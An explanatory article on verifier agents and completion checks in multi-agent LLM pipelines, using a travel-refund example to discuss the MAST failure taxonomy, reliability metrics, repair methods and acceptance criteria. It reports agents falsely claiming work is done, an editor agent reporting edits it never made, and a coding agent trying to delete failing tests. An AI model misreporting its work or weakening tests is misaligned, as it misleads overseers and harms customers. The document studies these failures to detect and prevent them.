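# Verifier agents and completion checks in multi-agent LLM pipelines

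## What a verifier is and how a multi-agent run ends

In systems built from large language models, a verifier is anything that checks whether a piece of work is done and reports the result. It can be a ten-line program, a second model or a person with a checklist. Verifiers are most needed when several models share a task, because the model that marks the task complete is often not the one that did the work.

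*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines an agent as an artificial entity with a prompt that sets its starting point, a record of its conversation, and a way to act on its surroundings, such as calling tools. A pipeline consists of several agents working on one task, together with their tools and the hand-offs between them. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or plain code, assigns the work and routes messages. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the models, gives them tools, stores their progress, and starts or stops them.

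Every run leaves a trace, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. It also leaves an environment state, which is what the files, database or web page now contain, regardless of what the agents wrote about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the SQL database.

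Suppose a travel service's pipeline has four agents: a planner that also acts as orchestrator, a booking agent, a payment agent and a messenger. A customer wants to cancel a trip. The task counts as done only if it meets three written conditions, called acceptance criteria: the booking has the status "cancelled", the database holds a refund of $686 to the customer's card, and a confirmation email has been sent. The booking agent cancels the booking. The payment agent looks up the card and calculates the amount, but no refund reaches the database. The messenger, relying on the other agents' notes, emails the customer that the trip is cancelled and the $686 is on its way. It then tells the planner that everything is done, and the planner ends the run.

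*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a real trace in which an airline agent told a customer it had updated the reservation and refunded $686, while the database had no record of it. Such runs are hard to spot because most of their steps may be correct. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks of this sort (changing bookings, processing refunds, updating insurance claims) and found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the backend. A successful tool call and a courteous closing message are therefore weak evidence that the whole job is complete.

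### How a run can end

A termination condition is the rule that stops a run, for example after a completion message, a passed check, or a set number of steps. It is not guaranteed to trigger when the work meets the acceptance criteria, so the agents' report of the work can differ from its actual state in several ways.

| Ending | In the travel pipeline |
|---|---|
| Finished and reported | Booking, refund and email are all in order, and the messenger reports as much |
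| Finished but still running | All three are in order, but the agents go on confirming and repeating steps |
| Unfinished and admitted (honest failure) | There is no refund, and the messenger admits it or hands the case to a person |
| Unfinished but claimed complete (false success) | There is no refund, and the messenger reports that it went through |
| Cut off with no claim | A step limit or a crash stops the run before anyone reports anything |

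MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of multi-agent system failures, includes runs that continue after the work is finished, under the name "unaware of termination conditions". The extra model calls waste money, and in a pipeline that can issue payments, a repeated step may issue a second refund.

Honest failure and false success both leave the customer without the $686, but in an honest failure somebody knows the run failed, while in a false success the customer gets an email saying it succeeded. False successes made up nearly half of all failed runs in two of the three customer-service domains that Advani examined.

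Runs that stop without a claim deserve more attention. Advani also analysed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where an agent reports "success" or "fail" by writing to a status field. The analysis covered 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written a status and excluded 3,120 in which it had stopped mid-task without writing one. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the proportion may not carry over to current systems. A monitor that checks only for false claims will miss runs with no status, but a harness can detect a missing status without any judgement.

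Premature termination covers any run that ends before its acceptance criteria are met, whether the agents report that the work is unfinished, claim that it is finished, or write nothing.

### Accuracy, completeness and reliability

Cemri and colleagues name accuracy, completeness and reliability in one breath as the things that verification ought to guarantee. They need different checks.

Accuracy is whether what the agents did is right. A refund of $668, or one to another customer's card, would be inaccurate. Completeness is whether anything required is missing, and this is where the travel pipeline fell down: the cancellation was correct, and the refund never happened. Li and colleagues test for both at once. Their checks compare the final database with the required one and reject wrong, missing or extra effects. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the verdict on the run is the product of them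 all,

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m,$$

so a single missing refund brings the whole verdict to zero, however well the rest of the job went.

Checking whether something is missing requires a list of what should be there. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which agents play the staff of a small software company. It measures completeness as the percentage of generated programs that contain no "placeholder" code. This is simple to compute, but a chess game with no placeholders can still lack castling. The travel run would also pass such a test, since nothing in it is labelled "to do".

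Reliability is whether the result holds when the same task runs again. *$\tau$-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure for it called pass^k: the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

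$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 15 successes in 20 trials and k = 3, this comes to about 40%. Anthropic gives a simpler calculation, in which an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a 0.75³, or roughly 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Current models still do much worse on this measure. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts, but its pass^20, the share of tasks it solved every time, was 47.53%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. If Opus had had the same 66.5% chance on each task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20 attempts (0.665 to the twentieth power), so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. It never failed on a little under half the tasks and succeeded in just over a third of attempts on the rest. Someone building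 a check would therefore do much better to focus on tasks that have failed before than on tasks picked at random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly to include consistency over repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, the ability to predict one's own failures, and limits on the harm a failure does. They score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. Consistency in this sense is useful but does not imply correctness, since an agent that always fails gets the same full score as one that always succeeds.

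Checking a single run cannot establish reliability, which requires repeated runs from the same starting state. Li and colleagues reset the database and open an isolated session for every attempt, because a refund left over from one attempt could make the next look finished.

### Three kinds of verifier

What matters most about a verifier is the evidence it can reach.

An executable check is a program, such as a test suite or a database query. In the travel pipeline, it would look up refunds for the booking, find none, and fail the run. It reads the environment state directly, so the messenger's prose has no influence on it. But it checks only what its author specified, so a query on the refunds table would not detect that the email promised the money by Friday when the bank needs ten days. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but says they can be brittle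 when a valid result doesn't match the expected pattern.

An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict from the material it is given and takes no action of its own. It can assess things that no query captures well, such as whether the email explains the cancellation clearly, but it can't see the database. A judge with the full trace might notice that the payment agent never called the refund tool. If the agent called the tool, and the tool returned "accepted" but then failed to write the refund to the database, the judge couldn't detect the failure because the trace would look exactly like that of a successful run.

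A verifier agent is a language-model agent that uses tools to gather evidence before it gives a verdict. For example, it could query the payments table, open the booking page and read the sent mail. It has the judge's flexibility and can also inspect the environment state, but it requires more model calls. It can also fail in the same ways as other agents. It may lack permission to read the relevant table, or it may stop checking once it finds the word "cancelled" on the booking page.

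People can do all of this too. Anthropic says human graders are the gold standard for quality but are slow and expensive, and suggests using them to calibrate model-based graders.

The division between reading the work and running it goes back to the role-playing software teams of 2023. ChatDev had a reviewer, which read the programmer's code without executing it, and a tester, which ran the program and passed on the errors. A subtask ended after two modifications that left the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation. Neither condition tested whether the program met the user's requirements. Review and testing together raised the share of executable programs from 74% to 88%, but the share without placeholder code fell from 62.5% to 56%, possibly because replacing a faulty function with a placeholder can get a program to run. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) set up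 a similar team with five roles, including an Engineer who wrote the code and a QA Engineer who wrote test cases. Their first versions overlooked errors during review, which they attributed to hallucination, so they had the Engineer write and run unit tests, with at most three retries. This raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, by 5.4 percentage points. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), the QA Engineer in the code released in 2023 had its own loop, in which it wrote a test, ran the code and debugged it for up to five rounds.

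### When the verdict is wrong

Adding a reviewer does not settle whether the reviewer is any good. A verdict can go wrong in either direction.

| | Work meets the criteria | Work does not meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Verifier fails it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

Cemri and colleagues describe a case of false acceptance. A chess program written by ChatDev compiled and went through its review phases without being checked against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that made it unusable. Cemri and colleagues also found that many verifiers in multi-agent systems checked only whether the code compiled or whether "TODO" comments remained, even when prompted to verify thoroughly.

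A check that is too narrow can cause false rejections. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in a later version of $\tau$-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

The two errors cause different harm. In the travel pipeline, a false acceptance leaves the customer $686 short and nobody investigates. A false rejection sends a finished job back to the payment agent, which may pay twice.

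Studies of verifiers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, when the verifier returns a score instead of a yes or no. If every successful run is paired with every failed run, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher score. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same calculation to agents' confidence in their own work.

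Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement. Kappa can be much lower than accuracy. When Cemri and colleagues first compared a language model's failure labels with those of human experts, accuracy was 0.89 but kappa was 0.58, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 74% of the time.

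## Diagnosing runs that stop early or are wrongly declared complete

A database query can show that a run failed, but somebody has to read the trace to find out why. The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. A fixed list of failure types makes the reading easier. With one, two people can compare their readings of the same trace, and a developer can count failures to see whether a change to the pipeline made one type rarer. Cemri and colleagues published such a list, MAST, in March 2025 and revised it in October 2025. The figures below come from the revision, because earlier versions give different ones.

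Labels don't help if the trace leaves out the relevant events. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite that runs 12 multi-agent systems and records them in one format. It lists details that ordinary logs tend to miss, such as how many times an agent retried a step, what triggered the retry, and each agent's final status and error. In the travel pipeline, if the log omits retries, a refund that the payment agent attempted three times could look like one it never attempted.

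### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without starting from a list of expected failures. They wrote down what went wrong in each trace and kept comparing and regrouping their notes until they found nothing new in further traces. This took each expert more than 20 hours. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification.

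They then tested whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. In each of three rounds, three annotators independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. That is high, but the whole exercise covered only 15 traces. The annotators had also spent about ten hours settling their differences, so a newcomer working from the printed definitions would probably agree with them less. In a further round of human labelling, kappa was 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two general-purpose systems that had not been used to build the taxonomy.

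Labelling all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks by hand was too slow, so Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its prompt contained the trace, definitions of the 14 failure modes and some examples labelled by people. Compared with the experts' labels, o1's had a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of 94%. The accuracy overstates how well it did, because most modes are absent from any given trace and "no" is usually the right answer. Precision was 0.83 and recall 0.77, so about one in six of the labels it assigned was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of those the experts had found. Cemri and colleagues also warn that an automatic annotator may confuse modes with similar symptoms. At an average of $1.80 per trace, this is a reasonable way to learn which failures are most common in a system, but one labelled run isn't enough to justify a redesign.

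### What the percentages count

Four of the 14 modes concern how a run ends or how somebody checks it.

| MAST mode | Meaning | Share | In the travel pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | An agent ends the task or exchange before the objectives are met or the necessary information has been passed on | 6.2% | The planner ends the run with no refund in the database |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip the check, or check only part of the result | 8.2% | The planner looks up the booking status and nothing else |
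| Incorrect verification | An agent does check, and gets it wrong | 9.1% | The planner reads "$686" in the payment agent's notes and confirms the refund |
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise that the run should end | 12.4% | The agents keep confirming a trip they have already cancelled and refunded |

The percentages must be shares of all the labels assigned, not of runs, so the first row does not mean that 6.2% of runs ended early. Cemri and colleagues call the figures "prevalence" without naming a denominator, but the 14 shares add up to 100% even though a single run can carry several labels. Step repetition has a share of 15.7%, which would be 258 of the 1,642 runs, yet Cemri and colleagues count 327 runs with step repetition among just the 400 that used open-source models.

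In those 400 runs, premature termination accounted for about 5% of the labels but occurred in 99 runs, or about one in four.

The distribution of failures also depends on the mix of systems. Three frameworks (AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev) supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, mostly on maths problems, exam questions and small programs. AppWorld, where agents act on a user's accounts much as the travel agents do, supplied 30. A booking system will probably have a different distribution of failures, so its operators would need to count their own.

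### What the failures look like in a trace

MAST has no label for false success, so an agent's untrue claim can be classified under several headings. HyperAgent, a software-engineering system, has a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. In one run, the editor reported modifying a function in Flask, a web framework, but had changed nothing. The executor exposed this by running a test script, which failed because the function did not recognise the new parameter. Cemri and colleagues label the case premature termination.

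In another HyperAgent run, the executor said the output it was returning was just an example, but the planner thanked it for running the test and carried on as though the test had passed. That trace is labelled as disobeying a role and withholding information, so searching a labelled collection for premature termination would find the Flask case and miss this one. It helps to add a custom tag for any claim that the environment state contradicts.

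Failing to stop can also spoil a correct answer. In one trace from AG2, a framework for building agent conversations, the task was to find how much a man had spent at a market. The assistant correctly calculated $4,500, but then calculated how much he had left and gave that amount, $5,500, as the final answer. In another AG2 run, the problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and the assistant said so. The conversation had no way to end on that response, and the other agent kept telling the assistant to continue and to put the answer in a box.

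The verification failures also differ in kind. MetaGPT, like ChatDev, was asked to write a chess program and did not fully implement the rules. The tests that Cemri and colleagues print for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each make a legal move and check that the board accepts it, so a program that allowed any move would pass them all.

In one peer-review system, an agent was asked how long a painter needed for the remaining 7 of 12 rooms, at 7 hours a room. It answered 14 hours, an error a human reader would catch at once. A second agent had the right answer, 49. The first agent reviewed that solution, objected to a correct calculation, rated its confidence in that feedback 10 out of 10, and kept its answer of 14, so more review steps of this sort would not have helped.

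### The same model can fail in opposite ways

Cemri and colleagues compared 30 traces from each of the seven systems. Premature termination was frequent in AppWorld, step repetition in OpenManus, and both step repetition and incorrect verification in HyperAgent. In their AppWorld set-up, a supervisor talks separately to one agent per service (email, music and so on) and has no fixed workflow for determining when every part of the task is done. They suggest this may be why runs end early. The travel pipeline has the same weakness if the planner has to infer from a series of messages that the task is complete.

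The clearest evidence that system design matters comes from running one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same 100 programming tasks in two systems. In ChatDev, 1 run ended prematurely, and in 94 the agents failed to recognise that they should stop. In MetaGPT, the corresponding counts were 47 and 3. Errors by the o1 annotator can't plausibly explain such a large reversal.

The number of verification failures also depended on the system. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the design and misalignment categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute ChatDev's fewer verification failures to its separate review and testing phases.

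Ma and colleagues ran their 12 systems repeatedly and reached a compatible conclusion. The pattern of interactions between agents stays fairly stable from run to run, while the order of calls varies, and the architecture largely determines how reproducible a system is. So when comparing a failed trace with a successful one, a different order of steps is often harmless, but a missing exchange, such as the payment agent never contacting the payment service, deserves a closer look.

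Some runs end early for reasons other than the layout of the agents. A model may wrap up because its context window is nearly full, or a later session may mistake earlier progress for a finished job.

### Two changes to ChatDev

A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it improves the results. Cemri and colleagues tested one this way in ChatDev, using GPT-4o. They had seen the agent playing chief product officer end discussions with the CEO agent before the two had dealt with all the constraints. In the MAST taxonomy, this counts as disobeying a role, though its effect is to end the discussion early.

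The first change rewrote the role prompts so that only a superior agent could close a conversation, which gave the CEO the final say. On a set of 32 small programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, which Cemri and colleagues report as "+9.4". The new prompts also told the tester to cover edge cases and not settle for superficial ones, so the gain can't be attributed to the CEO's final say alone.

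In the main text, Cemri and colleagues describe the second change as a check against the task's high-level objective. In the appendix, they describe it as a new workflow. ChatDev's phases, which originally ran once in a fixed order, now repeat until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the reviews have been satisfied or the number of rounds reaches a cap. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. Since the loop also gave the agents extra rounds of work, a fair comparison would have given the original ChatDev the same number of rounds without the new check.

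These results correspond to 8, 11 and 13 of 32 programs. If the runs are treated as independent, the larger difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so chance could explain a good part of it. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the two changes raised ChatDev's score from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%.

A second case study, on AG2, had mixed results over 200 maths problems and six repetitions. One version rewrote the prompt to include a verification section and to allow the answer "None" when data was missing, an option that was needed for the unsolvable problem above. Accuracy rose from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. Another version split the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. Accuracy rose to 88.83% with GPT-4o but only to 85.50% with GPT-4, and the GPT-4 gain was not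 statistically significant.

### Do the labels hold up on newer models?

All of this work used models of the GPT-4o generation or older. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to newer ones. Its agents investigate IT incidents, using the alerts, logs and configuration of a failing cloud service to identify the component that caused the failure. These are single agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools (a design called ReAct), so MAST's labels about communication between agents fit them only loosely, but its verification labels apply more easily.

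Incorrect verification separated failed from successful traces more sharply than any other mode.

| Model | Failed traces with incorrect verification | Successful traces with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |

Step repetition, by contrast, was common in both successful and failed traces. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in more than half of each, so an alarm based on repetition would often flag successful runs.

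If half of all runs fail, these ratios imply that a Gemini trace labelled with incorrect verification has about an 82% chance of being a failure. For GPT-OSS, the weaker model, the chance is about 65%, which leaves a lot of doubt about whether the run failed.

Jha and colleagues also report an overall share for each failure mode "across our trajectories", but these shares match MAST's published percentages almost exactly, so only their comparison of failed and successful traces should count as new evidence.

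### Causes or correlates

The gap between 66% and 14% does not show that better checking would have prevented the failures. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has already failed to catch its own mistake. An annotator who knows the outcome will also be inclined to apply the label. Jha and colleagues do not say who or what assigned the labels, or whether the outcome was hidden during labeling.

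Cemri and colleagues did hide it from their annotator, and found a much smaller gap. In ChatDev, incorrect verification appeared in 25% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones; in MetaGPT the figures were 27.8% and 16.7%. Missing or incomplete verification was more common in MetaGPT's successful runs (16.7%) than in its failed ones (5.6%). Premature termination and failure to recognise the end appeared only in failed runs. But the rates are consistent with about 30 runs per system, in which case premature termination occurred in only one failed run of each. It would also rarely appear in successful runs, because ending early by definition leaves objectives unmet.

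A run may go wrong well before anybody checks it. When Jha and colleagues traced how their agents had missed the faulty component, they found that many had never looked at it or had never fetched the evidence against it. Agents seldom ignored evidence they already had. In one experiment, the researchers reordered the investigation so that the path from symptom to cause came first, without adding information. The rate at which a majority of runs got the right answer improved by 14–70%, depending on the model. The label "incorrect verification" could accurately describe the last step of such a run but be little help in deciding what to fix.

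For example, suppose a database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The memory error looks like a root cause, so an agent may stop there and recommend a restart. But extra traffic from upstream filled the memory, and it will fill again after the restart.

To fix this, they moved control of the investigation from the model to a program. The program chooses which component to examine next, records the findings, reopens a component when new evidence affects it, and stops when nothing is pending or the budget runs out. The model judges one component at a time. With GPT-5.1, the share of true root causes found in at least two of three runs rose from 11.4% to 88.6%. A ReAct agent given the same procedure as written instructions, without the program, scored 2.9% on the same measure.

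This is much stronger evidence about design than a table of labels, but it does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the program changed the search, the memory and the stopping rule together. Jha and colleagues claim that the new design eliminates MAST's system-design and verification failures, but they publish no MAST labels for its runs, so that claim remains untested.

### Using the labels to repair a run

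Lu and Zhang (2027) apply the taxonomy to failed runs in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, released in July 2026 under a 2027 conference copyright. Their system, MARS, starts from a trace and a saved copy of the pipeline's state after every step. An LLM judge checks the trace for each of the 14 modes, names and explains any failure it finds, and scores the run between 0 and 1. A second prompt compares that diagnosis with the trace. MARS can then return the pipeline to the step where the failure began and add advice, continue from the current step with the advice, or let the agents continue without it. The agents run for four more steps, and the judge scores the result.

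MARS repeats this up to 75 times, using a search method that favours promising branches but still tries neglected ones. It stops early only if the judge awards a full 1.0. To award that score, the judge must find no failure and must derive the same answer from data that a tool returned, and the answer itself must rest on that data. The judge gives an answer without such support at most 0.3 and labels it as incorrect verification, however plausible it looks.

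Lu and Zhang tested MARS on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of questions that require web browsing and file handling. They collected 1,584 runs across four ways of organising the agents and four models, of which 1,310 failed. With GPT-5.4-mini and a central manager, repair with MARS raised the share of GAIA tasks solved from 35.8% to 60.0%. DoVer, an earlier repair method that edits only the central manager's plans and messages, reached 51.5%.

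Lu and Zhang tested how much of this improvement is due to MAST by removing its failure modes from the judge's prompt and keeping everything else the same. They used Qwen3-30B on 66 GAIA tasks, of which the original runs had solved 8. Repair raised the total to 17 without the failure modes and to 20 with them. Most of the benefit evidently comes from going back and trying again. Three runs of the full system under these conditions solved between 18 and 20 tasks, so the failure modes may add as little as one task.

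In MARS, the researchers also had known solutions to compare every answer with, so they could send only the failures for repair. The travel company is running a live pipeline and doesn't know which of its cancellations went wrong. Restoring a saved state also can't recall an email that a customer has already read.

### Working through the cancelled trip

The cancellation from the previous section, with its missing $686, shows how to use the labels without leaning on them too heavily.

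1. *Which acceptance criteria does the environment state fail to meet?* Start with the database and leave the agents' messages for later. Only the refund is missing. Since the messenger reported that everything was done, this is a false success.

2. *What ended the run?* The planner did, on receiving the messenger's report. A crash or a step limit would have pointed to the harness. Here the label is premature termination, and the thing to examine is what the planner accepts as grounds for stopping.

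3. *Where did the agents' account first depart from the database?* Work backwards from the email to the payment agent's notes. If the trace contains no call to the refund tool, the payment agent stopped after calculating the amount. If it announced a refund and never made the call, MAST has a label for that too, a mismatch between reasoning and action. If the call is there and the tool returned "accepted", the agent passed on what it had received, and the search moves to the payment service.

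4. *Who checked the refund, and against what?* The messenger relied on the other agents' notes and the planner relied on the messenger. Neither queried the refunds, so the label is no or incomplete verification. Had the planner set out to check the refund and confirmed it from the notes, the label would be incorrect verification. The first calls for an extra check, the second for better evidence in a check that already exists.

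5. *Does the outcome change if only that step changes?* Use a test copy of the pipeline and its database. Restore the state from just before the payment agent finished, instruct it to issue the refund, and let the run continue several times. Then restore the state from just before the planner stopped, and require it to query the refunds first. If the first change reliably produces the refund, the payment step was at fault. If the second leads the planner to send the job back, the missing check explains why a fault in one agent reached the customer.

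## Writing down what counts as done before work starts

The diagnosis of the cancelled trip began with a refund that should have been there. Nothing in the finished run would have revealed that, because a database has no row for a refund that nobody made. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) scores completeness as a fraction:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{requirements addressed}}{\text{total requirements}}.$$

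A checker can work out the numerator of this fraction by inspecting the work, but the denominator has to come from another source. An agent that writes the list of requirements after finishing will probably list what it did, and so judge the work complete.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* applied the score to the written reasoning of models that solve programming problems. Completeness problems affected 44.5% of tasks and were the largest source of failure. Longer reasoning reliably recovered the missing items only if the extra steps addressed them.

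### From a request to acceptance criteria

Suppose the customer wrote, "Please cancel my Lisbon trip and refund me." The request covers two of the travel company's three criteria, the cancelled booking and the refund. The third, the confirmation email, comes from company policy.

Each criterion should state one condition, so that it can fail on its own. "The trip is cancelled and refunded" combines two conditions, and a verifier that finds the word "cancelled" may mark both as met.

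Completion criteria should also be observable, meaning that a checker can look up whether they have been met. "The payment agent has processed the refund" is a poor criterion because the payment tool can return "accepted" without writing a refund to the database. "The refunds table holds one refund of $686 for this booking" is better. The company should work out the $686 from the fare rules and the original payment before the agents start. If the criterion uses the payment agent's figure instead, the check won't catch a mistake in that figure.

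The hardest property to get is joint sufficiency, which means that if all the criteria hold, the task really is done. A good test is to try to invent a bad run that would pass. For example, if the customer has another trip booked for June, a run that cancels both trips, refunds the Lisbon fare and sends the email meets all three criteria. The customer never asked the company to leave the June trip alone, because nobody would think to say so.

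*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants had to fill in a template before using a model to write code. They wrote acceptance criteria in Given–When–Then form, which states the starting situation, the event and the required result. The most demanding template also asked for invariants, which must hold in every valid run, and negative requirements, which state what must not happen.

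| Criterion, when the run ends | Where to look | A run that it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon booking has the status "cancelled" | Bookings table | The agent cancels the wrong trip |
| There is exactly one refund for that booking, of $686, to the card that paid | Refunds table | The agent calculates the amount and stops, or pays twice |
| The customer has a confirmation email that gives the same amount | Sent mail | The email promises $668 |
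| The customer's other bookings are as they were | Bookings table, compared with a copy from before the run | The agent cancels the June trip too |

The last row is another reason to write the criteria early, because the harness has to save a copy of the bookings before the agents change them. Otherwise there will be nothing to compare the final bookings with.

It also helps to record the words of the request or the company rule that each criterion came from, and the evidence that later satisfied it. *TraceDev* (2026) describes a program that ChatDev wrote from a use case. The code followed the main flow but left out an entry condition requiring the agency to be logged in. This requirement was written down, and linking each requirement to the code would have exposed the omission.

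### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with software projects that are too long for one context window. The work is split into a series of sessions, each with no memory of the one before. Given a request like "build a clone of claude.ai", Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole app at once and leave features half-built. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that earlier sessions had made progress, and declare the job done.

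Anthropic responded by having the first session write a list of features before any session built them. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 entries. One entry describes the "New Chat" button creating a fresh conversation, followed by five steps for checking this and a "passes" field set to false. Each later session reads the list, chooses one unfinished feature, builds and tests it, and may then set its "passes" field to true.

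Small entries spare a session without any memory from having to decide for itself what a working chat page includes. Every entry starts as failing, so a feature counts as unfinished until the agent shows that it works. Working on one feature at a time counters the agent's tendency to attempt everything at once.

The coding agent may change only the "passes" field, because an agent that can reword a requirement can also finish the job by lowering it. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), for example, a developer recounts how a coding agent tried to delete failing tests. He solved the problem by adding one line to the instructions: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage".

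Anthropic also relied on instructions, telling the agent in strong terms that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown text file. But Prabaker and Wilson (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format does not itself prevent destructive edits. A harness could enforce the rule by keeping the list where coding agents can't edit it directly and giving them a tool that changes only that one field. The developer whose agent targeted his tests thought that blocking edits to test files would be counterproductive. That objection is weaker for a list of requirements, which a coding agent has no reason to edit.

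The weak point of the design is that the agent that built a feature also marked it complete. Anthropic found that Claude would do this after running unit tests or sending a request to the server, without noticing that the feature did not work end to end. Telling Claude to test in a browser, as a user would, helped a great deal. However, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), ZenML's summary of the work, notes that Anthropic gave no quantitative results. The evidence for the feature list is therefore the engineers' own account of what worked.

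### Agreeing on the tests before the code

A list of hundreds of features written at the start can be wrong in detail. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, say such lists could force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. In the harness Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a high-level product specification and leaves the detail until later, so that an early technical mistake doesn't spread through the whole build.

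Before each sprint (a block of work on one feature), the generator, which is the agent that writes the code, proposes what it will build and how to verify it. A separate evaluator reviews the proposal for problems such as excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. Anthropic calls the result a sprint contract. For a program used to make retro video games, a planner agent wrote a specification with 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria, all for the level editor.

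In the travel pipeline, the payment agent might propose that its work is done when the refund tool returns "accepted". An evaluator could object that this doesn't prove a refund exists. Handling that objection before work starts takes one more exchange of files, but if it comes after the email has gone out, a customer already believes the money is coming.

Anthropic did not test the contract on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the contract contributed and how much came from the evaluator, which also tried out the running program. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the sprints, and the evaluator graded the whole build at the end. Anthropic kept the planner because the generator attempted too little without it. In a music program built this way, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification explicitly called for it.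 A stronger model may not need 27 criteria per feature, but its evaluator still needs something to check the product against.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the planner write the checks. Its system, VeriMAP, divides a task into subtasks, names the outputs each must produce, and attaches verification functions to each one. A verification function is either Python code or a plain-language instruction for a model to apply. The agent doing a subtask never sees the whole task. The subtask passes only if every function passes. Otherwise the agent gets the explanation or error message and tries again, up to three times by default, after which the planner revises the plan.

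The most useful comparison is with MAP-V, which also plans and verifies, but whose verifier has only the subtask's instruction to check against. In both systems, GPT-4.1 planned and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks. The table also includes GPT-4.1 working alone with the same tools.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | MAP-V | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
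| HumanEval (short coding problems) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder coding problems) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP beat MAP-V by about 12 points on the two hardest sets and by almost nothing on the news questions. It beat GPT-4.1 alone by only 0.4 points on Olympiads. Xu and colleagues report a 9.8-point gain on Olympiads in their introduction, which matches their results with a different planner, o3 (68.4% for VeriMAP and 58.6% for o3 alone). On the news questions, VeriMAP did worse than MAP-V when the planner was o3 (by 10 points) or Claude Sonnet 4 (by 14 points).

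The verifiers' error rates help explain the gains. On BigCodeBench-Hard, MAP-V's verifier accepted wrong work in 71.62% of tasks. MAP-V got the other 28.38% right, so its verifier apparently passed everything. VeriMAP's verifier accepted wrong work in only 22.97% of tasks, but it rejected correct work in 21.62%. Revising the plan raised VeriMAP's accuracy from 31.1% to 40.5% but did not improve MAP-V's, as one would expect if MAP-V's verifier hardly ever rejected anything.

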